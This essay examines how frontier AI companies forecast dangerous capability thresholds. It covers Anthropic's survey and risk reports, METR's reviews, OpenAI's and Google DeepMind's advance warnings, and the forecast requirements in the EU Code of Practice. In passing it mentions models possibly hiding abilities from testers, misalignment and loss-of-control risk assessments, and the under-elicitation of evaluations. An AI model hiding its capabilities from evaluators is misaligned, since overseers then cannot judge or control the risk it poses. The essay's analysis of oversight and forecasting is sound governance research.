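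Anthropic could bring the forecast up to the standard of the goals by writing something like, "We see a 40 per cent chance of crossing the automated research threshold by 31 March 2027, if our computing power grows as planned. We will review this on 15 January." The log could then record any change to the 40 per cent just as it records a change to a deadline.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI gave forecasting a more prominent place in its first framework than in its second. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". The opening of the 2025 version describes OpenAI's approach as "tracking and preparing for" dangerous capabilities. This difference in wording is weak evidence on its own, because an introduction isn't binding and it is hard to prepare for a capability without some idea of when it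 will arrive.

However, the rules changed in the same direction. Collman, Rogero and Brewer report in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that OpenAI said in 2023 it would restrict development of models it predicted would reach its highest risk level, "critical", without mitigations. That rule could take effect before a model became dangerous, which gave the company some lead time. The 2025 wording quoted by METR instead requires safeguards during development if a model "reaches" the critical threshold.

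In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Stelling and colleagues gave the 2025 version of the framework a zero for test frequency.

The difference had practical consequences in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had critical cyberattack abilities. The tests dated from the previous few days, and staff had reached their conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that the model does meet the threshold. Staff may have privately expected this result, but a rule that depends on reaching the threshold gives very little notice. The rewrite of the framework would be a good opportunity to restore the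 rule based on prediction.

In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. The new document has a section on risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice calls for estimates of when models will reach new tiers, so that section is another place to look for an OpenAI forecast.

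Google DeepMind has moved towards earlier warnings. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April changes, describes new "tracked capability levels", at which the company assesses and mitigates risks that are significant but below the critical level. These should give staff more time, though the company still has to estimate how far a tracked level is from a critical one.

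Google DeepMind also promised, in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, to assess the likelihood of exceptional jumps in ability before and during training "where appropriate". This is close to a forecasting requirement. If the company removed "where appropriate" and kept the results, it would begin to build a track record.

### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues marked each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. Each of the four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A framework scores zero on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent on one it meets to the highest standard. Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones.

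The frameworks scored poorly, with a median of 18 per cent and a top score of 34 per cent, for Anthropic's. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems.

Three of the criteria touch on forecasts or assumptions. One asks whether the company has credible plans for showing that a dangerous model won't cause harm, including when it will need to reach technical milestones given the growth in capabilities it forecasts. Another asks for the assumptions behind those methods, for example that models aren't hiding abilities from testers. The last asks how the company allows for improvements made after testing, ideally with a margin based on forecasts. Here are the scores for the seven companies, in per cent:

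| Company | Overall | Plans tied to forecast progress | Assumptions behind safeguards | Allowance for later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | 34 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta | 21 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Amazon | 18 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These three criteria together count for only 3 per cent of the total score, with 1.5 per cent for the one on plans and 0.75 per cent for each of the other two. They also cover forecasting only in part, because the assumptions they refer to are about whether a safeguard works, not when a model will become dangerous. None of the 65 criteria covers whether a company has checked an earlier forecast, so a company could lead the ranking without passing any of the four tests.

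The scores have other limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They judged only what the frameworks contain, so a company with good private forecasts and a short public document would score badly. They assessed Anthropic's 2025 policy, which has since been replaced. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 per cent. But Stelling and colleagues published a reason for every score, so readers can dispute it.

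They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a changelog or an explanation. Without either, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company learned something new or just wanted more freedom to act. They would have the same difficulty with a forecast that changed without a record.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise the frameworks more harshly. They think AI that far surpasses people would most likely lead to disaster, but they argue that the frameworks fall short even by the standards of ordinary engineering. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but represents only their own views.

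They mainly object that companies treat their measurements as the truth. To show this, they insert missing words into the companies' own sentences. They add "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that its second-tier safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, and "we assess to" where Google DeepMind wrote about models that pose severe risks. Each insertion marks an assumption that a register would need to list, usually that the tests would have found the danger if it were there.

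A statement that a model is below a threshold can leave out the remaining chance that it is above it. Suppose staff think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and their tests would miss the ability a quarter of the time but never raise false alarms. If the tests find nothing, there is still about a 6 per cent chance that the model is dangerous (0.05 ÷ 0.85). Staff could record this result as "the model is below the threshold" or as "there is a 6 per cent chance that the model is above the threshold", but the two statements would probably lead to different decisions.

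Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers for the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the rates of missed dangers and false alarms, and the risk they are willing to accept. They point out that NASA frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop. They think AI companies avoid such numbers because honest ones would alarm investors and politicians.

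Their claim that none of the frameworks provides for putting probabilities on anything is slightly too strong. They reviewed Anthropic's policy of March 2025. Version 2.2, released two months later, required informal forecasts, and Anthropic's changelog lists only a security change between the two, so the March version very probably required them too. Google DeepMind's promise to assess the likelihood of exceptional jumps is also a partial exception, which they acknowledge. But neither rule produced a public estimate of risk, so their broader criticism stands. Stelling and colleagues' scores also support it. No company received more than 10 per cent for attaching probabilities to the level of risk it would accept, and all twelve received zero for a fully numerical definition.

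The essay covers documents from 2023 to early 2025, and companies have since replaced several of them. Anthropic's risk reports now include an overall assessment of risk, which answers part of the criticism, though the policy doesn't require it to be a number.

Their hardest requirement is an estimate of the danger from things nobody has thought of. A register can't list those, but it can help a company estimate how often they matter. If ten forecasts failed and in four cases the cause was missing from the register, the company has a rough idea of how much its registers omit and could widen the ranges in its next forecasts accordingly. This figure would be only a starting point, because ten cases are few and a catastrophe may not resemble an ordinary forecasting error.

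### The case for flexibility

Companies have reasonable grounds for avoiding fixed rules. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while understanding of AI risk is still "nascent and evolving". Anthropic found in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also found that tests fixed beforehand could miss new risks or be too cautious.

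In GovAI's commentary on Anthropic's rewritten policy, two writers argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They at first reacted rather negatively to the loss of the pause commitment, then came to see the new policy more favourably. They think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't honour, and they value the roadmap and risk reports for the information they provide. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

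Stelling and colleagues help clarify this disagreement by distinguishing two purposes a framework can serve: helping a company learn how to manage risk, and letting outsiders hold the company to account. Flexibility helps with learning but makes accountability harder, and they judge that current frameworks are better suited to learning. A record of forecasts would serve both purposes, because staff could learn from their errors and outsiders could see whether they were doing so.

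The arguments for flexibility apply mainly to promises about what a company will do. A company that makes a forecast can still act as it likes, and it can revise the forecast the next day as long as it keeps the old version. Outsiders have more need to know what a company expected at the time of a decision when the company has kept more freedom to decide later.

A company might object that the public will treat any date it publishes as a promise. That concern may be why Anthropic chose the phrase "plausible, as soon as". Giving a probability for the date would reduce the risk, since few people would mistake a 30 per cent chance for a commitment.

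GovAI's point about incentives also applies to forecasts. When reaching a capability threshold early could have forced a pause, staff had a reason to predict that it would be reached late. Anthropic has since narrowed its commitment to pause, which should make frank forecasts easier, but in the same revision it seems to have dropped the requirement to make forecasts.

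## Forecasts in model cards and risk reports

Staff make forecasts even when a framework doesn't call for them, because a current model is hard to judge without some view of what it will be able to do in a few months. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet replace a junior researcher, based mainly on what sixteen employees expected of that model over the next three months.

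### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its policy still had a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February lists the evidence that the model fell short:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems | About 21 of 45 solved on average |
| First internal suite of AI research tasks | At or near the top score on most tasks |
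| Second internal suite of AI research tasks | 0.613, just above the cut-off of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None of the participants" thought the model met the threshold |
| Rate of improvement from model to model | "Relatively steady" for about a year, with low confidence |

The designer of the second suite had set the cut-off of 0.6 by judgement. A score below that would have ruled out that the model was equal to an entry-level researcher, but a higher score was inconclusive, so Anthropic relied on the survey.

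Asking staff is reasonable because short tests with clear goals leave out much of a researcher's job. The people surveyed said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. Anthropic also tried to avoid asking only enthusiasts by including people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

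The most important question was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, run programs and check its work). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Five of the sixteen participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. It would have been more accurate to report that fifteen participants put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct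 answer.

### METR's review of the evidence

METR saw the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this.

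METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, and found none critical. These are the ones that concern the survey:

| Problem | Grade | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent | Significant | Offer "less than 1 per cent", or accept any percentage |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant | Add other evidence, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and research spending |
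| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Report the answer as missing |
| The wording hinted at the expected result | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic went back only to staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor | None proposed |
| Only sixteen people answered | Minor | Ask more people, and record how long each had used the model |

The survey's title included the safety level that a positive result would trigger, and its opening line described staff's answers as a main input for "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that this framing made staff somewhat more likely to give reassuring answers.

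The follow-up may deserve a more serious grade than minor. Anthropic went back only to people who gave worrying answers, which corrects mistakes in one direction even if the conversations are fair. If some people misread the question as an easier test than Anthropic intended, others may have misread it as a harder one and answered "unlikely", and nobody would have asked them what they meant. METR, which had seen only summaries, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

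METR's doubts about self-assessment came from its own research. In a trial it published in 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, but the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that isn't evidence that people have become better at judging their effect. In Anthropic's survey, staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

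METR also disputed what the answers could show. Anthropic treated a model that could not fully automate AI research as low risk, but AI could speed up research dramatically long before it reached full automation. Progress could be much faster if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of how models perform in each field.

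Both assumptions are load-bearing, and neither was a claim about Claude Opus 4.6. A survey that fixed every fault listed in the table would still not have tested them.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It agreed because its own tests showed the model lacked the necessary abilities, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

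### The terms of the review

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, though it made no redactions, and could veto publication. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. METR shared a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then wrote a second version that took into account corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In its summary of 8 May, METR recommended the original version, which still included the complaint about the missing answer.

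A reviewer who expects a veto may soften a finding in advance, even if no one ever uses the veto. This is less of a worry here because METR's published verdict was unflattering. METR said it hoped to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

Anthropic held the same veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a later review of a different part of the August report. The reviewers relied solely on the report, changed some minor wording after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. Anthropic again redacted nothing. METR had far more access for its November study of research speed, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. Reviewers who see little can usually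 publish all of it, so an absence of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been.

### Why the answer has no score

An answer of "under 50 per cent" fits someone who thinks the event almost impossible and someone who thinks it nearly as likely as not. The Brier score treats these two people very differently:

| What the person believed | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
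|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 49 per cent | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Lower scores are better. If the model had become a replacement for a junior researcher by May, the first person would have scored very badly and the second somewhere in the middle. If it had not, the first would have scored almost perfectly and the second hardly better than a coin toss. Since the survey didn't record which of them had answered, nobody could use later events to judge whether Anthropic's staff were good at this kind of forecast.

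METR's proposed answer of "less than 1 per cent" would nearly solve the problem. Anyone who chose it would score at most 0.0001 if the event did not happen and at least 0.98 if it did. Letting people choose any percentage would be even better, because the company could average the answers. If eleven people said 10 per cent and five said 60, the average would be about 26 per cent. A manager would probably treat that figure very differently from a report that most staff thought the event unlikely.

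The wide range matters for decisions as well as scores. A company could reasonably wait for the next round of tests if the probability were 1 per cent, but would need safeguards almost immediately if it were 49 per cent. Anthropic's "very low" rating referred to the risk of catastrophe, which is different from the chance of the model replacing a junior researcher. But Anthropic had based that rating on the model's limited abilities, so it needed to know how confident its staff were about those limits.

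### When the three months ended

Anthropic had announced its determination on Claude Opus 4.6 by 10 February, so the three months ended no later than 10 May. METR's review, published on 8 May, is the closest thing to a public check on the forecast. Anthropic does not seem to have published its own check.

METR's evidence suggests that the event did not happen, but it doesn't quite test the forecast. Staff had forecast what the model could become with better tools inside Anthropic, while members of the public did not have Anthropic's code, its internal tools or a junior researcher's job to give the model. To check the forecast properly, Anthropic would have had to give Claude Opus 4.6 the best tools available in May, assign it several weeks of an entry-level researcher's real work and compare the results with a person's.

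By then Anthropic had little reason to do so. Its researchers were using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, by March, so improving the older model's tools would have served mainly to settle the forecast. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy on 24 February, two weeks after the determination. The new threshold was based on replacing its whole research staff instead of an entry-level researcher, so the survey's question lost its official purpose before the forecast was due.

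Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, a month too early to show whether the forecast was right. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about the model and concluded that it too was below the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model had outscored top human performers on every automated research task, so those tests could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

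On 28 May, after the three months had ended, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This comparison is a sensible way to assess a weaker model, but it doesn't depend on whether the February forecast was right. No step in Anthropic's process required it to return to the forecast, so the company could easily forget that it had made one.

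A register would probably list the outcome as "cannot tell", with a note that public evidence pointed to "did not happen". Anthropic could have learned more by recording one more prediction in February, such as the longest research assignment the model would be able to finish by May. Staff could have tested that on the old model in an afternoon, even if no one still wanted to use it.

### The August risk report

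Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives its length as 186 pages, compared with just over 100 for February's. Anthropic had written in February that its reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident about the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. That condition was a rough signpost, because Anthropic had not specified how much confidence it would have to lose.

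Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July, including "Model 2", an unreleased system somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, but was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". According to the report as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

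The loss of confidence is hard to measure because the threshold being assessed also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August opens with policy changes since the previous report, including a new threshold for automated AI research. In February, the company had argued mainly that its model could not fully automate research. In August, it also had to estimate how much AI was speeding up research, and a speedup is harder to rule out than full automation. Neither report gives a probability, so a reader can't tell how much of the loss of confidence came from the models and how much from the new threshold.

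#### Which assumptions Anthropic revisited

The August report revisits some of February's conclusions. Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating for one of its weapons risks from "very low" to "low" after the discovery that its filters had been off for contractors' chats. It also raised its current rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

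Both corrections are welcome, and a register should include ones like the first. But they concern safeguards and incidents, so readers can't use them to check whether staff had correctly predicted what Claude Opus 4.6 would be able to do.

The February report's other important assumption was that progress had been steady. The August report has new evidence on this, which Mowshowitz describes in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the Opus models were on the established trend, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic did not think that AI assistance had caused the jump.

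METR's November study casts more doubt on February's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. If METR is right, the faster period had begun about four months before Anthropic described progress as relatively steady.

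The February estimate wasn't careless, since four months may include only one or two new models and Anthropic had stated its low confidence. But a signpost would have made it more useful. For example, Anthropic could have written that a model more than three months ahead of the trend would count as evidence against steady progress. Claude Mythos Preview might then have prompted a formal review in April. Instead, readers had to compare two reports published six months apart.

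#### A better measure and a missing forecast

Anthropic added a measure, CoBench, that could support a forecast. It measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 per cent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

| Model | CoBench score | Distance from 85 per cent |
|---|---|---|
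| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 30.2 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 34.7 points |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 22.2 points |

A numerical threshold set before any model reaches it is much better than asking staff whether something is "unlikely". It still depends on the assumption that diagnosing old problems is a good proxy for doing research, but researchers also have to choose which problems are worth solving. Anthropic removed the tasks that Claude Mythos Preview could do reliably, which keeps the test difficult but makes the scores depend on which model was used to filter the tasks.

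The measures also give different results. Model 2 is well ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points ahead on the general index, which is about a month's progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic may not have trained it in the broad range of skills that a public product needs. That is plausible, but CoBench could also overstate Model 2 if its tasks happen to suit the model.

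Anthropic could have used these scores to forecast when a model would reach 85 per cent. Going by Mowshowitz's account, its misalignment assessment covered only existing models and the ways they might affect their successors. Mowshowitz also wanted projections of future risk, but accepted that the report was already very long. A table of thresholds, dates and probabilities would take up only half a page.

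The report contains one dated forecast, about a different technology. An expert Anthropic interviewed expected the first general-purpose chip that could stably convert biological information into digital information to be three to five years away, so the forecast can be checked between 2029 and 2031. Anthropic gave no comparable date for its own threshold, which it declared met in November, less than three months after publishing the report.

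Anthropic planned to finish a list of safeguards before its models reached the automated research threshold. The list included its unusually ambitious security projects, complete records of AI development activity, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better internal testing of its filters. The plan relied on an implicit forecast that no model would cross the threshold before all of these were ready. Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of them.

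Anthropic reported the filter testing and the security projects as largely finished only in October, about a month before the declaration, so the margin was small even for these two items. A register would have listed each safeguard's expected finishing date and the probability that the capability threshold would be crossed before then.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. METR had asked for leading indicators of this sort in its review of the February report. Each measure could serve as a signpost once someone has decided what value would change a forecast.

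### OpenAI's advance warnings

OpenAI has twice warned the public that its models would soon reach the "High" level in its framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI first gave the biology warning in February 2025, in the system card for its deep research tool. It wrote that several of its tests showed its models were close to the High level, and that it expected rapid improvement to continue and take them across soon. It repeated the warning in a longer public statement on 18 June, which also described its safeguards. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry.

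In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High level in cybersecurity but that later models would cross it in the near future. In December it supported this forecast with scores on "capture the flag" exercises, which involve finding hidden text in a vulnerable system. Scores had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said it would therefore plan as though each new model could reach the High level. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

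| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| First warning in a system card | 25 February 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Longer public warning | 18 June 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| First model treated as High | 17 July 2025 | 5 February 2026 |
| Notice from the first warning | Nearly five months | Eleven weeks |
| Notice from the longer warning | Four weeks | Eight weeks |

These warnings were useful because OpenAI could prepare safeguards in advance and apply them when it released the models, and anyone who had read the early system cards also had time to prepare. The company also stated its main assumption, that rapid improvement would continue. By contrast, it gave almost no notice in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the next level up, "critical".

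However, the warnings were too vague to score as forecasts. "Soon" has no deadline, and OpenAI gave no probability. In a later system card, OpenAI could have reported that the event had happened, but not whether it came earlier or later than the company had expected. Planning "as though" each model could reach the High level is a sensible precaution, so no result could prove it wrong.

It is also unclear whether the predicted event had happened. In both cases OpenAI said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level and was acting as a precaution. Because OpenAI also decides when to apply the High label, its forecast of when the label would apply could hardly be wrong. This is no reason to suspect bad faith, since the precaution costs OpenAI money and makes its products less convenient.

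Outside evidence can help show whether a model given a high rating as a precaution actually has the ability in question. OpenAI defined its High level in biology partly by what novices could do, so Active Site's laboratory trial with novices is directly relevant. The trial was small and did not test ChatGPT agent in particular, but its result is some evidence that OpenAI took the precaution before the danger existed.

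### Google DeepMind's cyber alert

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds for cyberattacks, the one tied to the critical level at which a model gives attackers substantial help. Google DeepMind wrote in June that later versions might reach that critical level within the next few months. It responded by speeding up work on safeguards and testing the models' cyber abilities more often.

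Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and found that it too had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level, so the gap between the two was at least five months. This is useful evidence because outsiders have few other ways to estimate the gap. It doesn't show that the gap is long enough, because a company whose safeguards take 15 months would need ten more months of warning.

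The outcome of the alert was easier to check than that of Anthropic's survey. Google DeepMind reports on the same critical level for each major model, so a reader can find out later whether a model crossed it, even if nobody planned to check the forecast. But the company had said only that a crossing was possible within a few months, so when none had happened by November, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. If Google DeepMind had given a 30 per cent chance of a crossing by the end of November, the forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.09, and the next alert would have been easier to interpret.

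### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Assumptions stated | Outcome | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026: under 50 per cent chance that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Modest improvements to tools and scaffolding | No credible public report that it could | Partial, in METR's May review; no score possible |
| Anthropic, August 2026 (implied): its planned safeguards will be ready before the automated research threshold is crossed | None for the date of the crossing | Two sets of safeguards reported largely complete in October; threshold declared met in November | Progress log for the safeguards, which doesn't cover the crossing |
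| OpenAI, February and June 2025: models will soon reach High in biology | Rapid improvement will continue | ChatGPT agent treated as High in July 2025, as a precaution | Precaution reported in the system card; no score possible |
| OpenAI, November and December 2025: models will soon reach High in cybersecurity | Rapid improvement will continue | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High in February 2026, as a precaution | Precaution reported in the system card; no score possible |
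| Google DeepMind, June 2025: a model may reach the critical cyber level within a few months | Later versions will keep improving (implied) | Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it in November 2025 | Result of the new test published; no score possible |

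## What regulators ask companies to record

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice under which AI companies estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger and give the assumptions behind each estimate. Anthropic once required its staff to write informal forecasts, but later seems to have dropped the requirement on its own authority. A company that has signed the Code can't drop its estimates as easily, because it has committed to a regulator that it will make them.

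The EU's AI Act is binding, but it gives little detail on how companies should assess and reduce risk. The Code of Practice offers them a voluntary way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

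The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Meta had said it would not sign, but that it must still comply with the Act. Signing reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time but would then have to show compliance in some other way.

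### Estimates of when a model will reach the next tier

Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, a signatory sets "systemic risk tiers", which are much like capability thresholds, for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do.

Measure 1.1 then commits the company to estimate, for each of these risks, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must justify it, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

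The estimate concerns models that a company will "have", so it includes those that only the company's own researchers use.

However, the Code only requires an estimate for the next tier. Suppose a company expects to reach its next tier in 10 months and the one after that in 20, and the safeguards for the later tier take 15 months to build. The company doesn't have to give the regulator an estimate for the later tier until it reaches the earlier one. By then it has only 10 months left to build the safeguards. A careful company would look two tiers ahead anyway.

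The permitted formats are also loose. "Between 2027 and 2032" would seem to comply because it is a range of dates, but it gives no probability of a crossing within the lead time. If the crossing happened in 2033, nobody could say whether the forecast had been bad or just unlucky.

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to use "best efforts" to gather evidence for their estimates through post-market monitoring, which includes user feedback, bug bounties and work with outside researchers. But this monitoring starts when a model goes on sale, and the best evidence about the next tier often comes from a model the company hasn't released, such as Anthropic's Model 2 in the summer of 2026. Measure 3.1 partly addresses this by listing forecasts of computing power and algorithmic efficiency among the ways to study a risk.

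A company's estimate can also affect what it is allowed to do. Under Measure 4.2, if a signatory can reasonably foresee that its risks will "soon" stop being acceptable, it must take appropriate measures before going ahead. The rule means a forecast can trigger work on safeguards in advance, but it also gives staff a reason to predict a late date. Requiring companies to state their assumptions offers some protection, because a regulator can see when a late date depends on an optimistic doubling time.

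In the chapter's opening principles, signatories also recognise that the regulator will understand information about future developments "as subject to change", so a company that gives an estimate is not promising that it will hold.

### Conditions that would undo a safety justification

Before releasing a model, a signatory must also write a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the justification has been materially undermined, for example because a listed condition has come about.

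These conditions work as signposts, although they are not called that. The invented company might write in January 2027: "Our justification assumes that our testers bring out most of what the model can do. The justification will no longer hold if outside testers get the model to score more than ten points higher on the same virology test." If outside testers get it to score fifteen points higher in March, the company has to reopen the report within a reasonable time.

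A company must update the report at least every six months if it covers one of the company's most capable models on the market. Exceptions include when the model hasn't changed or the company will release a stronger one within a month.

Measure 7.3 includes another forecast. The company must describe in broad terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capability. The next report may well arrive about when those six months end, so anyone with both reports can check the earlier forecast against the later report.

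Taken together, the measures cover much of what a register contains:

| Register field | Nearest provision | What a company could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Measure 1.1: assumptions behind each estimate | A number and a period that would let the assumption fail |
| Forecast served | Measure 1.1: one estimate for each risk with tiers | The decision that depends on the estimate |
| Evidence | Measures 1.1 and 3.5: justifications and best efforts to gather information | The evidence against |
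| Confidence | Measure 1.1: a probability distribution, if the company chooses that format | A probability for each assumption |
| Effect if false | None | The change in the expected date |
| Signpost | Measure 7.2: conditions that would undo the safety justification | Conditions that would undo the timeline estimate |
| Owner | Commitment 8: responsibilities for managing risk at each level of the company | A named person for each assumption |
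| Review date | Measures 1.3 and 7.6: yearly for the framework, usually six-monthly for the report | A date for each assumption |
| Outcome | None | Any comparison with the old estimate |

The row on signposts shows the main weakness in how the parts fit together. Companies state their assumptions about timing in the framework but state the conditions for failure in the Model Report, which concerns a model that already exists. A company could therefore list an assumption about the growth of computing power in its framework without naming any event that would show it to be wrong. Adding the phrase "and the conditions under which these estimates would no longer hold" to Measure 1.1 would fix this.

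### Whether anyone has to compare the estimate with the outcome

None of the chapter's commitments or measures explicitly requires a company to do so, but three of them come close.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories must keep the information in their framework up to date, including estimates, and explain in a changelog how and why they changed it. Suppose a company estimated in 2026 that it would reach cyber tier 3 in 2029, but one of its models reaches that tier in 2027. The company must then estimate when it will reach tier 4. It could write "Tier 3 reached; estimate now refers to tier 4" in its changelog, explaining how and why the text changed without mentioning that the old estimate was two years too late.

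Measure 1.3 also requires a company to assess its framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The assessment covers whether the company's processes suit the way it expects to develop and use its models over the coming year. It also covers past cases where the company didn't follow its framework, which don't include poor forecasts made in good faith.

The wording in Measure 4.1 is more promising. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in their assessments, "e.g. under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can only account for historical accuracy if it has measured it. If its past assessments had missed a dangerous ability in two cases out of ten, it should presumably leave a wider margin next time.

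But this is only an example, so a company could allow for uncertainty in some other way and still comply. The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum, and the text here uses "e.g." instead. The "similar assessments" are also most naturally read as assessments of risk from an existing model, not estimates of when a later model will cross a tier.

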